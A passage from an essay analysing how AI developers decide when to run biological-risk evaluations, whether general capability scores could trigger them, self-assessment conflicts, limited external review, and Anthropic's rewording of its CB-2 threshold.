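Assigning a level takes weeks of expert work, so developers also need a rule for when to do it. Early rules relied on computation. Anthropic's October 2024 version called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months of accumulated improvements made after the main training. Effective compute counts better training methods as if they were extra computation, so a run with twice the computation and methods twice as efficient counts as a fourfold increase. In its first framework, also from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to assess its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of further tuning.

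How often such a rule fires depends on the pace of progress. Anthropic's current policy gives an example in which computation and efficiency each triple in a year, making a ninefold increase in effective compute. At that rate:

time to a fourfold increase = ln 4 ÷ ln 9 ≈ 0.63 years, or about 7.6 months

The six-month limit would therefore come first, and the compute rule would matter only if progress were faster than in the example.

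Anthropic's first policy also required a sixfold buffer, meaning tests had to show that a model with six times the effective compute of the one tested would still be below the threshold. At the same pace, a sixfold increase takes about ten months. The buffer depends on predicting how dangerous skills grow with scale, which the company found it couldn't do. In its policy updates, Anthropic (2026) admits that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish the buffer, and that it relied on observation and rough predictions. It thought the risk was small because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that precise predictions might become necessary later. The 2024 revision dropped the sixfold figure.

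The current rules are looser. Anthropic publishes a general risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis whenever it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has already analysed, though it doesn't put a number on "significantly". OpenAI tests every frontier model it plans to release, agents that substantially advance the frontier even if they stay inside the company, and smaller updates with unexpectedly large gains. It also tests existing models when there is a significant change in how people can use them, such as when their weights are published. One reason to move away from compute is that, as OpenAI notes, advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities with less training than before.

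### Could general capability do the job?

A general score such as the ECI captures the results of better reasoning as well as bigger training runs, so it looks like a better trigger than compute. The argument for using one goes like this:

1. A developer can get a general score for any new model quickly and cheaply.
2. Models with similar general scores have similar biology skill.
3. Biology skill does not jump between one test and the next by more than a safety margin allows for.
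4. Once the trigger fires, there is time to run the biology tests and prepare safeguards.
5. So a developer can safely put off the biology tests until the general score has risen by a set amount.

The first premise is sound. For the second and third, the thirteen models with published scores on the Virology Capabilities Test give a rough idea of the margin. Their scores rose by 1.1 percentage points per ECI point. Claude Opus 4.1 was the furthest above that line, by six percentage points, which is equivalent to about 5.5 ECI points. The leading models gain about 14 ECI points a year, so Opus 4.1's virology score was nearly five months ahead of the level expected from its general score. A trigger with a margin of six months' progress would have narrowly covered all thirteen models.

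Those thirteen models are all general flagships from three companies. Other models depart much further from the trend. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 beat GPT-5.5 by nine points on unpublished laboratory protocols, while OpenAI found the two comparable outside biology. Adding a margin to a trigger based on the general score doesn't help here, because that score hardly changes and never reaches the trigger. A rule based on training compute would probably have failed too, since further training on one subject normally takes far less compute than the original run. OpenAI's framework has a similar gap. A model fine-tuned from one that the company has judged to be below High ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to expect a significant gain, and that exception only works if someone thinks to look for one.

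OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is a milder case. A tester who prioritized models by general score would have tested Qwen3-Coder first, even though it is much weaker in virology.

GPT-Rosalind-6 is GPT-6 Astra with fewer refusals. Its capability has not changed, so it would count as already tested under a rule based on capability, even though users can get more help from it. OpenAI's rule about changes in the conditions of use suits this case better than any score.

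Little harm results when a model's general scores rise more than its biology scores. GPT-5.5 was ahead of GPT-5.4 on the index but set no record on any of the three ABC-Bench tasks in SecureBio's tests. Qwen3-Coder's lead over Llama 4 Maverick did not extend to virology either. A developer who ran the biology tests on these models because of their general scores would have spent some money and learned that the biology scores had not changed much.

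The fourth premise holds for exams but not for trials with people. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for one week in April 2026, which was enough time for four written tests, two sets of agent tasks and a round of questioning by experts. A trial like the one in Cambridge needs eight weeks in the laboratory, plus time for recruitment and analysis. A trigger that fires when a model is nearly finished therefore leaves enough time to test the model's knowledge, but not to test what people can do with it.

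The conclusion in step 5 therefore doesn't follow, because it uses a general score to excuse a model from testing. A large rise in general capability is still a good reason to start biology tests early. The same tests should also be run after any training aimed at biology, after any loosening of refusals, and about every six months. Outside testers would probably gain most from using a general score to trigger tests, since they have to choose among dozens of open-weight models on a small budget, while most flagship releases get tested anyway.

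### Marking their own work

Developers assign risk levels to their own models, which is the obvious objection to the system. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, and at OpenAI the company's leadership does. Both companies have a commercial reason to prefer a lower level.

The evidence is mixed on whether this has biased the results. When Anthropic and OpenAI were uncertain whether a model had reached one of the lower levels, they always chose more safeguards, which is the opposite of what the objection predicts. The upper levels are a better test because crossing them would be more expensive, and in uncertain cases there, the companies have decided against more safeguards.

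Outside checks are limited. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* broadly agrees with Anthropic but doubts one of the supporting tests. It estimates that human participants in a biological sequence modelling task had two to ten times the resources given to Mythos 5.1, which could make the model look weaker than it is. It also notes that Anthropic gave outside testers an early version to examine for other risks, such as the model acting on its own, but disclosed no such testing for chemical and biological risks. SecureBio has reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports with access to non-public data, and the Mythos 5.1 reviewers want the same for every major release.

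Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only when a risk report is heavily redacted and covers a model that crosses the threshold for automating AI research. A model could cross CB-2 without triggering a review, although the trust that helps oversee the company can ask for one at any time. OpenAI commits to outside evaluation when it judges that a release warrants deeper testing and suitable testers are available.

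The companies also keep many of their rubrics private, so outsiders often can't tell what a score means. They have a serious reason, since a detailed marking scheme for a weapons plan is partly a guide to writing one. Ho and Berg partly accept this, but note that developers also leave out harmless details, such as the highest possible score or how hard the testers tried to get the model's best work. Anthropic now promises to acknowledge each redaction and, where it can, briefly explain it. It also shares complete reports with at least 200 employees, who can object if the public version misleads. These measures give some protection against outright false claims but do little to help a scientist check the marking.

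In June 2025 Ho and Berg could find no information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested for biological risk. xAI has since published results. Risk levels provide no information about models from developers that don't have them. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) names only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as vetting users for access to advanced capabilities.

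### Moving the thresholds

The last objection is that developers change the rules when a model gets close to a higher risk level. One such change is retiring a saturated test, as OpenAI is considering with TroubleshootingBench. This is usually justified, and the bigger risk is that replacements come too slowly. The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 found no new automated test for CB-2 since late May 2026.

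Changing the definition of a level is harder to defend. Anthropic rewrote its CB-2 threshold in May 2026, the month before it assessed Mythos 5. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record of changes to the company's documents, the earlier wording concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The new wording requires the model to "functionally substitute" for a world-leading specialist. Anthropic calls the change a clarification that matches the real threat more closely.

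The rewording has some justification. Almost any good research tool helps an expert team to some extent, so a generous reading of the old wording could have covered a search engine, and a threshold that everything crosses gives no guidance. But the new threshold looks higher. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 could probably accelerate expert teams developing a novel weapon and materially increase their chances of success, which sounds a lot like significant help. The model might well have crossed the threshold under the earlier wording.

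The change in wording may have made little practical difference this time, because Anthropic tightened the safeguards anyway. It matters more for anyone using the levels to follow progress, since "below CB-2" meant something different in June than it did in April. When statistical agencies redefine unemployment, they publish both the old and new series for a while. Anthropic could do the same by judging each new model against both the old and new wording.
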